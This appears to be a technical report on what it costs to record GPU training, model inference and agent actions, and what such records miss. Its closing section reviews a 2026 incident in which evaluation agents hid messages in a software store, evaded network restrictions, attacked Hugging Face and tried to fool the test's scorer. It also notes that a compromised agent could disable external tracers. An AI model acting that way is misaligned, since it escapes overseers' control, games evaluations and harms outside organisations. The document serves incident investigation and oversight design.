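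The raw figure of 864 TB a day may be much too high. Zhou and colleagues also estimate that 10,000 GPUs produce 6 to 60 GB of raw traces a minute, or 0.6 to 6 MB per rank. That estimate is consistent with 10 MB per rank per step only if a step lasts about 100 seconds or more. But they assume 15 steps a minute when calculating the upload rate for the summaries, and two of the jobs they describe normally took about 4 and 30 seconds per step. The per-minute estimate implies 60 bytes per kernel. With 10-second steps, 10 MB per step would imply at least 600 bytes, which is possible if the raw records are in a bulky text format, but they don't explain the difference. On their figures, the raw data could be anywhere from about 9 TB to 864 TB a day. The size of the summaries is less uncertain because it depends mainly on the number of different kernels, not on how often each one runs.

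Recording probably costs more in lost computing time than in storage. If ARGUS slows a 10,000-GPU cluster by 2%, the owner loses the work of 200 GPUs, or 432,000 GPU-hours over 90 days. Recording can still be worthwhile if it prevents larger losses. The 4,096-GPU job in the first section lost about 7% of its computing time to slow steps, so a recorder with a 2% overhead would have made up for that overhead by preventing a little under a third of the loss.

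Using 200 GPUs for incident investigation alone would be much harder to justify. But almost all of the overhead comes from recording kernels, which investigators need least. Call-stack samples and phase durations added negligible overhead in the tests, so a lab could keep those and leave kernel recording off.

### How reliable is the 2% figure?

Zhou and colleagues trained a Tencent model for 1,000 steps on 8 GPUs and again on 32, and compared the step times with and without ARGUS. Recording kernels added about 1% to 2% to the step time, and recording all three signals together added no more than 2%. ARGUS used about 2 GB of extra memory with 8 GPUs and 10 GB with 32, and this didn't grow as training went on.

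The ARGUS paper predicts that the overhead will shrink with larger models. This is plausible, because each kernel takes longer to run while the work of recording it stays the same. But random pauses matter more as the number of ranks grows, as the earlier calculation shows, and a test with 32 GPUs would hardly reveal them. The deployment on more than 10,000 GPUs shows that training can run with ARGUS on, but the paper doesn't compare the same jobs with and without it, so we can't tell how much it slowed them.

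The evidence that ARGUS is useful consists of five cases from the deployment. In one, a job of about 10,000 GPUs slowed from roughly 30 seconds per step to more than 90. The existing monitoring system reported a failed network port on one of the affected machines, so the operators blamed the network and scheduled a repair. ARGUS showed that eight ranks were taking 5.7 times as long as their group's average in a phase that involves only computation, which a network fault couldn't explain. Other ranks had to wait for these eight, so they reached the next data exchange late. Their communication looked unusually fast because the rest were ready by then.

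Training recovered as soon as the operators replaced the machines. The recovery alone doesn't identify the cause, because replacing a machine also removes its faulty port, but the slow computation is strong evidence against the network explanation. Incident investigators could miss the cause in a case like this if they stopped looking after finding one striking error message.

The automatic checks missed a slow rank in another job. An engineer looking through the charts noticed that it was taking 1.9 times as long as its peers in the backward phase. The job was training on images of different shapes, which can make durations vary by a factor of two or three even on healthy machines.

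### Recorders that collect less

Other companies reduce overhead by recording only some operations. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, uses a system called FLARE on more than 6,000 GPUs (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). FLARE times a list of important Python functions and the kernels that dominate training, which are mainly matrix multiplications and data exchanges. Time spent on anything else appears as a gap. FLARE calculates the share of each step that these gaps take up, and a large share suggests that something outside the list is slowing the job.

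Zhou and colleagues object that FLARE can identify only the operations on its list. If someone added a hidden computation to a training program, ARGUS would record the names of the extra kernels, while FLARE would probably show only a longer gap.

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on communication between GPUs. The system has monitored training at ByteDance since October 2024. It adds recording to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. NCCL splits the data into chunks, and during an exchange Mycroft regularly records how many chunks the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have arrived. If the GPU has prepared 40 chunks but the card has sent only 25, the problem is probably in the network or at the receiving end. If all three counts are stuck at 25, the problem is probably in the GPU.

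These counts are useful because faults spread quickly. When one rank stops sending data, the ranks that depend on it stop too, and within a few hundred milliseconds they may all look equally stuck. Mycroft looks for the rank that fell behind first. Deng and colleagues tested it with seven kinds of artificial fault on 32 GPUs, and it located each one within about 13 seconds. Its false-alarm rate in production is unknown because not every fault there has a known cause.

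Mycroft records about 3 TB of data a day from a 10,000-GPU job, and ByteDance deletes this data after one day. That is long enough to repair a machine, but Mycroft would be of little help to someone investigating an incident weeks later.

NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* describes the company's own NCCL recorder as always-on and low-overhead. Each record contains the type of exchange, its duration, the amount of data, the rank and the machine. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds software that loads these records into a database after the run. The software reduced the records of a 2,048-GPU job from 17.7 GB to 0.67 GB without slowing the training any further.

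NCCL Inspector's "always-on" logging is incomplete. According to Jia and colleagues, it samples exchanges rather than recording every one, so the amount of data it captures varies from run to run. Operators may also leave it off. Nebius, a cloud provider, offers the tool on demand, and its guide *NCCL Inspector* shows customers how to enable it for specific jobs. In the mode that feeds live charts, according to NVIDIA, the tool continuously overwrites its output file, so any history has to come from the monitoring database.

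PyTorch's flight recorder keeps a ring buffer of communication calls, storing each call's identifier, input and output sizes, state and the group of ranks involved. These records help because, according to PyTorch, the rank that first reports a timeout is rarely the one that caused it. In one case at ByteDance, the flight recorder showed that a single rank had never started an exchange that all the others were waiting for.

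If the buffer holds 2,000 events and each step produces 500, it contains only the last four steps. In Debian's copy of *FlightRecorder.hpp* from PyTorch 2.6.0, the buffer's default size is 0, which disables it. An operator has to choose a larger size and, according to PyTorch, turn on a separate setting that saves the buffer when a job times out.

| Recorder and source | Largest overhead test | Slowdown | Equivalent on 10,000 GPUs |
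|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS, Zhou and colleagues | 32 GPUs | Under 2% | Up to 200 GPUs |
| NCCL Inspector, Jia and colleagues | 2,048 GPUs | Under 2% | Up to 200 GPUs |
| FLARE, Cui and colleagues | 1,024 GPUs | 0.43% for language models | 43 GPUs |
| Mycroft, Deng and colleagues | 32 GPUs | 0.27% (from 1,116 to 1,119 milliseconds per step) | 27 GPUs |

The last column assumes that the slowdown stays the same on a larger cluster, which nobody has shown. FLARE's result is the most convincing, because it comes from more than a thousand GPUs and gives an exact figure. Mycroft's three milliseconds could be ordinary variation between steps. All four figures come from people who helped develop the recorder or its analysis software.

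Overhead also depends heavily on the profiler's settings. Deng and colleagues tested Nsight Systems, the profiler that broke training in Tencent's tests. With only GPU tracing on, it slowed their job by less than 1%. When they also recorded call stacks, steps took 1,900 milliseconds instead of 1,116. An overhead figure is therefore meaningful only together with the exact settings and the job.

### What these records leave out

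These recorders can point to a slow machine, connection or operation, but they reveal almost nothing about what the model learned. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its newest model plants security holes in the code it writes. If poisoned training documents were the cause, the recordings would look normal, because a poisoned batch is the same size as a clean one and the GPUs run the same kernels for the same length of time. The same is true if a faulty scoring program rewarded bad answers.

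Even some hardware faults don't affect the timing. Gershon and colleagues warn that corrupted GPU memory can go unnoticed until someone sees a rise in the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. A kernel record doesn't include the loss.

To investigate the planted security holes, the laboratory would need to know which data the model was trained on and when, how the scoring program rewarded the model's answers, which version of the code ran, and which checkpoint became the released model. Experiment-tracking tools such as MLflow, which researchers use to compare runs, already hold some of this. The training program sends them its settings and results during training.

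| Fact | GPU performance records | Experiment tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | At most, how long it took to load | The dataset's name and version, if the program reports them; the examples used at each step only if someone has added this |
| Rewards | Nothing | Usually the average at each step; individual scores only if the program reports them |
| Version of the training code | Nothing | Often the identifier of the last saved version, which may not include later edits |
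| Checkpoints | At most, how long they took to save | The files or their locations, if the program reports them |

The "git_rev" field in NCCL Inspector's performance records is easy to mistake for the version of the training code. Jia and colleagues suggest using it to find software changes that slowed communication. But AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin*, the guide to a version of the tool for AMD's GPUs, explains that the field gives the version of the recorder itself.

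The missing code version also makes ordinary slowdowns harder to diagnose. In three months at Ant Group, Cui and colleagues counted 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs: 78 were lasting, the kind that software or configuration changes cause, and 57 were sudden, mostly due to hardware. To trace a lasting slowdown to its cause, engineers need to know what changed.

Experiment trackers depend on the training program, which is their main weakness. A researcher can forget to report something, turn the tracker off for a quick test or delete a run that went badly, so, unlike ARGUS, these trackers are not always on. The cluster's launch software could fix much of this by storing the code version, dataset version and a job identifier before any program starts. The GPU recorder could then use the same identifier.

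The extra data would be small. Recording 50 eight-byte measurements at each of 100,000 steps would produce 40 MB. A complete list of the training documents in the order of use, with 5,000 documents per step and eight bytes for each, would take 4 GB. The kernel summaries from the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example would exceed 4 GB in half an hour.

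## What does it cost to record inference and the actions of agents?

Recording inference can take far fewer resources than recording a training run's GPUs, because each request needs only a record of about a kilobyte, however many kernels it runs. In published tests, tracing actions from outside the agent slowed its work by 0.2% to 8%. Text is cheap to store, but keeping a model's internal states for every request would be unaffordable.

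### One request, from the caller to the reply

In the opening example, an agent makes 14 model calls to repair a failing test. The first request reaches the model provider with an access key that identifies the customer, and a router selects the model version. Software then assembles the full prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and any retrieved documents. A safety filter may check this text before the model processes it. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a second filter may check the answer before the customer receives it.

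The table lists what an operator can record at each point. The last column gives the matching fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for naming the contents of such records, as of April 2026.

| Point in the path | What an operator can record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Customer, access key, time, network address | Conversation identifier, but nothing for the caller |
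| Choice of model | Name requested, exact version that answered | Both |
| Assembly of the prompt | System prompt and its version, tool descriptions, documents, full text in | The text is optional; no field for the system prompt's version |
| First safety filter | Filter version, score, decision | None |
| Inference | Temperature, random seed, token limit, tokens in and out, reason for stopping | All of these |
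| Second safety filter | Filter version, score, any text withheld | None |
| Reply | Response identifier, full text out | The identifier; the text is optional |

The exact version matters because a customer may request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later changes which version answers to the short name, a log with only the short name won't identify the model involved in an incident. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the recorded provider may also differ from the real one, as OpenTelemetry warns.

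Temperature and the seed control how randomly the model picks each token. Recording them makes a replay more likely to produce the same answer but doesn't guarantee it.

A filter's score is worth keeping even when the filter lets the request through. If a filter blocks requests that score above 0.80 and a harmful one scored 0.79, investigators can search for other requests that scored just below the limit. If the log recorded only the decision, they would have to run the filter again on every request, which is possible only if the texts were stored.

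At a kilobyte per request, not counting any text, a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce 1 TB of records a day. That is less than the 1.6 TB of daily summaries in the previous section's 10,000-GPU example.

### What an agent run adds

The agent's operator can also record what the agent does between its model calls.

| Event | What an operator can record |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | Agent name and version, task, who launched it, its permissions |
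| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, arguments, duration, result or error |
| Program that a command starts | Command line, parent program, files it opened or changed |
| Sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) | Its own identifier, its parent's identifier, the instructions it received |
| Network contact | Address, time, bytes in each direction, the program responsible |
| Reset of the working environment | Time, reason, which saved state the system restored |

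Agents often work in a disposable virtual computer, which the operator's software can reset to a clean state after a fault or between attempts, wiping any files the agent left there. These resets are easy to overlook, but if one isn't logged, an investigator who finds a file missing could wrongly conclude that the agent deleted it to cover its tracks.

Sub-agents also make it harder to count what one run did. If the main agent makes 14 model calls and starts three sub-agents that make 50 each, its own transcript covers 14 of 164 calls. The parent's identifier in each sub-agent's record lets an investigator find the other 150.

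### How much space text and internal states take up

A token takes about four bytes, either as English text or as a number that stands for the token. A very long transcript of 5 million tokens is about 20 MB, and a million of them would take up about 20 TB.

Internal states are far larger. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. If a model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers, saving them all takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token.

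| Record | Per token | One run of 5 million tokens | A million such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 20 MB | 20 TB |
| Activations of one layer | 16 KB | 82 GB | 82,000 TB |
| Activations of all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 6.6 TB | 6.6 million TB |

At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the text of a million runs would cost $400 a month, and storing their activations would cost about $131 million a month.

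A laboratory can usually recompute activations when it needs them by feeding the stored text through the same version of the model and saving the internal states. This avoids most of the trouble with replaying an agent, because the model only reads the recorded tokens and doesn't choose new ones. Small rounding differences may remain, and compact fingerprints of the original computation could help check the result. But the laboratory must still have the weights. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion of them, or 140 GB at two bytes each, which is about 2% of the space one long run's activations would fill.

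Text can also take up far more space than these figures suggest if the log stores the full input of every model call, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation each time. If a run makes 200 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 MB. Storing the full input of every call would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens, or 161 MB, about 100 times as much.

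OpenTelemetry's field for input messages contains the chat history for each call, so the same messages are stored repeatedly. A better design stores each message once and has later records refer to it. With this design, the log must also record when the agent's software shortens or summarises the conversation. Otherwise an investigator might think the model could still see an instruction that the software had already removed.

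Images need a separate storage budget. A 500 KB screenshot takes up as much space as 125,000 tokens of text, so an agent that takes a screenshot of a web page every few seconds could easily use more storage for screenshots than for text.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. In the agent trace described in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span covers the whole invocation, and beneath it are a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. The ten-minute run in the example would have 26 spans: one for the agent, 14 for model calls and 11 for commands.

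All the spans of one run share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and, unless it is the top one, its parent's identifier, so software can rebuild the tree even if the spans come from different machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes an internal Google tracing system that used the same scheme. The identifiers also help when two machines' clocks disagree. A server can't receive a request before the client sends it or answer after the client gets the reply, so Dapper's analysis tools use the client's times as limits on the server's.

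OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. A developer could change the agent's version number whenever the system prompt changes, which would partly make up for the missing field. A conversation identifier can connect several traces if a user returns to the same task.

The standard requires only two fields for every model call: the type of operation and the provider. It requires some others under certain conditions, such as the type of error if the call failed. It recommends, but does not require, token counts and the exact model version. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still produce records that are nearly useless to an investigator.

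OpenTelemetry advises tool makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. The same applies to the arguments and results of tool calls. In the example, the default record would show 11 uses of a command tool and how long each took, but not that one of the commands installed a package from an outside server.

Without the message text, it is also harder to tell which model call led to which command. The model's span and the tool's span are both children of the agent's span, so neither is nested under the other. The tool's span can include a call identifier, but the model's span includes it only in the message text, which is optional. An investigator would have to infer the connection from the order of events, which works for a simple agent but may fail when an agent runs several tools at once.

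For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The two can then have different access rules, so an engineer could examine slow requests without reading anyone's conversation, while an investigator with permission could follow the reference. Google's Dapper similarly stored the names of the operations that programs requested but not the data they exchanged. Engineers working on slow searches took common queries from a separate, secure log and used trace identifiers to match them with Dapper's records.

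The conventions are unfinished. The April text contains a reminder to document a common way of recording those references, and its section on streamed answers is empty. *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's website, directs readers to a new repository for the generative AI conventions. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, that repository was still marked as in development on 21 August 2026 and had no official release. A laboratory that adopts the conventions now should record which version it used, since field names may change before anyone reads the log.

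Several coding agents can already export this kind of data. OpenTelemetry lists VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose support for traces is in beta. Copilot users have to turn on export and content capture in separate settings. An organisation that wants always-on records would have to lock both settings centrally.

### Why Google sampled, and why agents are different

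Dapper recorded only a small share of requests. Its first production version kept one trace in 1,024, and Google found this enough for most work on busy services. Sigelman and colleagues tested the effect of different rates on a web search cluster:

| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
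| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The measurement errors were 2.5% for response time and 0.15% for requests handled, so the results of tracing 1 in 16 or 1 in 1,024 requests can't be told apart from no effect. Searches were clearly slower when every request was traced.

Sigelman and colleagues argue that sampling does little harm on a busy service, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. A rare incident won't recur that often, so sampling is likely to miss it, and Google's rate is even more likely to miss it than the 1% sample in the first section. If a laboratory keeps one run in 1,000 and a dangerous behaviour occurs in five runs, the chance of keeping at least one of those five is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%.

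Google's reason for sampling is also much weaker for language models. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and users noticed small delays. A model call often takes seconds. If making a record added a full millisecond to the 3.2-second call in the example, the call would take 0.03% longer. Dapper needed only about 200 nanoseconds to create and close a span, although writing the spans to disk added more. Its spans averaged 426 bytes, so a billion model calls a day would produce only 426 GB of records at that size. Sigelman and colleagues considered the overhead low enough to trace every request on services that handle dozens of requests per second, and they were introducing a system that would automatically raise the sampling rate on services with little traffic.

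If an operator does have to sample, it should keep or discard whole runs. Suppose a run makes 1,000 model calls and the system keeps each one independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. There is a 63% chance that it keeps anything from the run, and when it does, it usually keeps just one or two calls, without the events before and after them. Dapper avoided this in its central storage by converting each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeping the trace if the number was below a limit. Every machine that handles part of a trace therefore keeps or discards it consistently. For agents, the number should come from an identifier that covers the entire run, including its sub-agents.

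Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software that a developer has installed to save message content elsewhere should receive the content of every call, even if sampling discards the call's span. The text can therefore be kept when the timing data is lost, and the timing data is usually less important for investigating an incident.

### What tracing an agent from outside costs

Spans depend on the agent's own software to report what it does. Recording events from the operating system is more independent. Linux's eBPF feature runs small, safety-checked programs in the core of the system whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program starting or a file opening, and it doesn't require changes to the agent's code.

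*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines these events with the agent's conversation with its model. That conversation is encrypted in transit, so AgentSight reads the agent's messages just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption. It connects each reply to later actions by tracking which program started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching file names, addresses or commands in the reply with those the system used.

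Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by giving Claude Code three programming tasks and running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, studying a code repository took 132.3 seconds instead of 128.0, writing code took 23.6 instead of 22.5, and compiling a project took 92.7 instead of 92.4. The average slowdown was 2.9%.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (*AgentLoupe*, 2026) retested AgentSight on their own machine with similar tasks and a newer version of Claude Code. They also measured an average slowdown of 2.9%, from five runs per task. This is useful support because they were presenting a competing tool. But the close match is partly luck, since the results for individual tasks differed. For example, the slowdown for writing code was 4.9% in the first test and 2.5% in the second.

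AgentLoupe itself slowed the tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It labels each model call and passes the label to the programs, files and connections that result from it, which helps trace actions that happen long after the call. With this labelling turned off, the slowdown was −0.1% to 3.1%. As in the Darshan tests, the apparent speed-up can only be chance, because the model's response times vary and an agent may take a different number of turns to do the same job.

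Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, avoided this problem by leaving the model out of their test, which repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files. Over 90 rounds on each of two machines, Agent-Warden slowed the test by 0.2% or 1.1% on the faster machine, depending on how it stored its data, and by 3.5% on the slower one. A real agent would probably slow down less, because it spends much of its time waiting for the model. However, Agent-Warden records only programs and ordinary files, not network contacts or the conversation with the model.

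| Tracer and who tested it | Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Code, three runs per task | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | Claude Code, five runs per task | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues | Claude Code, five runs per task | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden, Cui, Gu and colleagues | Artificial file and program activity, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |

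These percentages matter less than the 2% for GPU training in the previous section. The tracers run on the machine where the agent uses its tools, which often has no GPUs. If the agent takes 3% longer, the GPUs that serve its model can answer other requests in the meantime.

The stored events also take up little space. While six agents worked together on a software project, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging related ones. At 500 bytes each, those events would take up about 1.6 MB.

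Monitoring an agent from outside its software can capture activity that the agent's own trace misses. Cui, Gu and colleagues had an agent's script write a file and rename it, and a separate program then read the file. Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from an agent's software, recorded the agent's part but not the separate program's, because that program never received the trace identifier. Agent-Warden, which monitors from outside, reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 attempts for each combination of storage method and machine. The test was designed to suit Agent-Warden, so this doesn't show how often it would succeed with real agents.

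These tracers also have gaps. Agent-Warden misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, and it can lose the labels on files when the computer restarts or runs short of memory. AgentLoupe cuts off each captured piece of traffic at about 128 KiB, though it marks the record as incomplete. Both rely on the operating system being trustworthy, so an agent that gained full control of the machine could disable them. If the model provider runs a tool such as web search on its own servers, a tracer on the agent's machine can capture the request and the answer but not which sites the provider's software contacted.

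## What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents have, and what was missing?

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face eventually had the text of almost every relevant agent run, including the models' reasoning, and copies of most messages the agents had sent each other. They lacked the exact times of individual actions, and some activity had vanished when the agents' working environments reset. For the first two weeks, the outside investigators also lacked most of the relevant runs.

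Two reports describe these records: OpenAI's own and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked in isolated environments without direct internet access and installed software packages from Artifactory, a software store that OpenAI ran internally. According to METR, about 1,200 agents left each other messages in the store, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that ran from 11 to 13 July.

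### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI lists three occasions before the attack when its staff or tools noticed something wrong, and one afterwards.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Timing relative to 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board in the store, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response | 46 days before |
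| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | The store had stopped working late the day before. Responders found an unauthorised user and changed settings | Took the store offline, replaced it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July | 6 days before |
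| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving the store's access permissions | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

OpenAI therefore had useful records well before the attack. The main failure was in how people used them. Responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the people leading incident response on 5 and 6 July were unaware of it.

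The decision of 27 June is hard to judge from the outside because OpenAI's report doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from either the models or the employees. To understand why a warning failed, an investigator needs to know who saw it, what else they knew and why they let the run continue. The employees' reasoning is important for record-keeping because an agent's transcript contains none of this information.

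### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, so it didn't point to Hugging Face either. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.

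The two companies then compared their records and found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's software store had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence, since two unrelated attackers can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it pointed to a particular machine at OpenAI. All three were very unlikely to match by chance.

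This worked without a shared run identifier, but it depended on luck. The agents had left their files in one place, and OpenAI preserved them before removing them from public view. If staff had deleted the files to stop the leak, they would have destroyed the credentials that led them to contact Hugging Face. Both companies also had to have names in their records. If Hugging Face had recorded only the number of outside connections, it would have had no hostname to compare.

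### What a 30-day retention period would have deleted

The first entry in OpenAI's timeline is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the software store, 91 days before the companies matched their records. OpenAI's report doesn't give a retention period for its logs. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, any log of that write would have been gone 61 days before the companies matched their records.

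The answer depends on when someone stopped the deletion.

| Date when deletion stops | Oldest surviving records | What has already gone |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, after the network scan | 28 May | The first file, the first message on 12 May and the first internet access through the store on 26 May |
| 5 July, after the outage | 5 June | Also a new way of reaching the internet through the store, from 4 June |
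| 20 July, after the match with Hugging Face | 20 June | Also the first two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of the store, from 17 June |
| 15 August, when METR returned for its third visit | 16 July | Everything up to and including the attack on Hugging Face |

Agents began using the store to exchange messages in May, while they were being trained on ordinary tasks. In the first message, an agent asked for a missing data file. Stopping the deletion on 20 July would have been too late to save 14 of the 69 entries in OpenAI's timeline. The earliest surviving entry would have been from 26 June, when agents were already telling each other how to get around the network restrictions. An investigator could easily have concluded that the trouble started in late June, during a cybersecurity test.

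OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs to find out how the model had learned to behave this way. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for finishing tasks by such means. Without the old transcripts, OpenAI could have described what the agents did in July but would have had much less evidence about why.

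The last row of the table shows that deletion can continue during an investigation. The incident was widely known by mid-August, but an automatic deletion rule would still have removed the transcripts of the attack unless someone had turned off the rule or copied the transcripts.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. According to METR, OpenAI replaced the damaged store with a fresh one on 6 July, which wiped the messages on the old board. OpenAI had saved a copy of the old store the day before, which is probably how it could trace the agents' activity back to April.

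Privacy and secrecy are better reasons than storage costs to delete transcripts after 30 days. At the storage price used earlier, a laboratory with a million long agent runs a month would pay only about $800 a month more to keep their text for 91 days instead of 30.

### The two sets of records that METR received

METR's investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of its material was from 7 July onwards.

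The first set was a copy OpenAI made on 20 July of the part of the software store that the agents used as their main message board. It contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents wrote their messages as directory names, starting them with "zz" so that they would appear first in reverse alphabetical order. About 1.2 million entries started this way.

About 87% of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. Each entry could hold only a limited number of characters, so the agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After putting the pieces together, METR had roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. It couldn't fully decode 1,366 of the files because they were incomplete or corrupted.

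This record existed because the agents happened to communicate through a system that kept what they wrote, not because anyone had designed it for investigators. The agents also used other channels, including other parts of the store and outside services. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the store in that period. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but didn't check it carefully.

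The second set was about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full chain of thought. They were useful mainly for showing what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for the solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mostly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Investigators could not have distinguished between these motives using a network log, because the agents would have broken into the same servers either way.

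METR's evidence for its view is good but not decisive. It had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The labels showed that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. The two explanations overlap, since an agent might study another agent's attempt either for the answer or to learn how the scorer would treat it.

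Investigators need a record of how the evaluation was set up as well as the transcripts, because the transcripts can't show what the agents didn't know about the setup. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

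### Missing times, lost activity and unexplained endings

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. METR had to estimate those by finding points where an agent had obtained the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the other messages evenly between those points.

Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 15:00, with 60 steps in between. METR's method would place the 30th step at 14:30. But if the 40th step was a command that took 40 minutes, the other steps took about 20 seconds each, and the 30th happened at about 14:10.

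METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because agents tended to see the time at several moments close together, so a hidden time usually had a known one nearby. The estimates were less reliable where known times were sparse or near the start or end of a run, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

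This was accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but not always to determine who did something first. For example, METR couldn't be certain of the order in which several agents had developed similar techniques.

OpenAI gave METR the exact times of 20 actions so METR could check its estimates, but said that recovering the rest wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. Saving the times in the transcript from the beginning would have been easy. If each of 1,300 runs had 10,000 actions, an eight-byte time for each action would take up about 100 MB.

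Resets caused a different kind of gap. When an agent's environment reset, its memory and transcript returned to an earlier state and lost everything recorded since, but its messages on the board remained. One agent noticed messages in its own name that it didn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also seemed to end too early.

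At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators were gone. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but it doesn't know what, and it didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the stoppage.

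Investigators would interpret the end of the runs differently depending on whether an operator stopped them, they crashed or a time limit expired. If a person at OpenAI had stopped them, for example, investigators would want to know what that person had seen. A single field recording why each run ended would probably have shown which of these happened.

### Why the first 285 transcripts were misleading

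METR worked with only about 285 transcripts during its first two visits. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the security flaws the agents had used. Searching this way is a sensible start to an investigation, but it finds only the kinds of behaviour someone already knows to look for.

To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 and traced 25% of them. Allowing for a few that the search had missed, the first set probably contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

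For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The rule worked better because it didn't depend on what an agent had said about the attack or how the agent had taken part.

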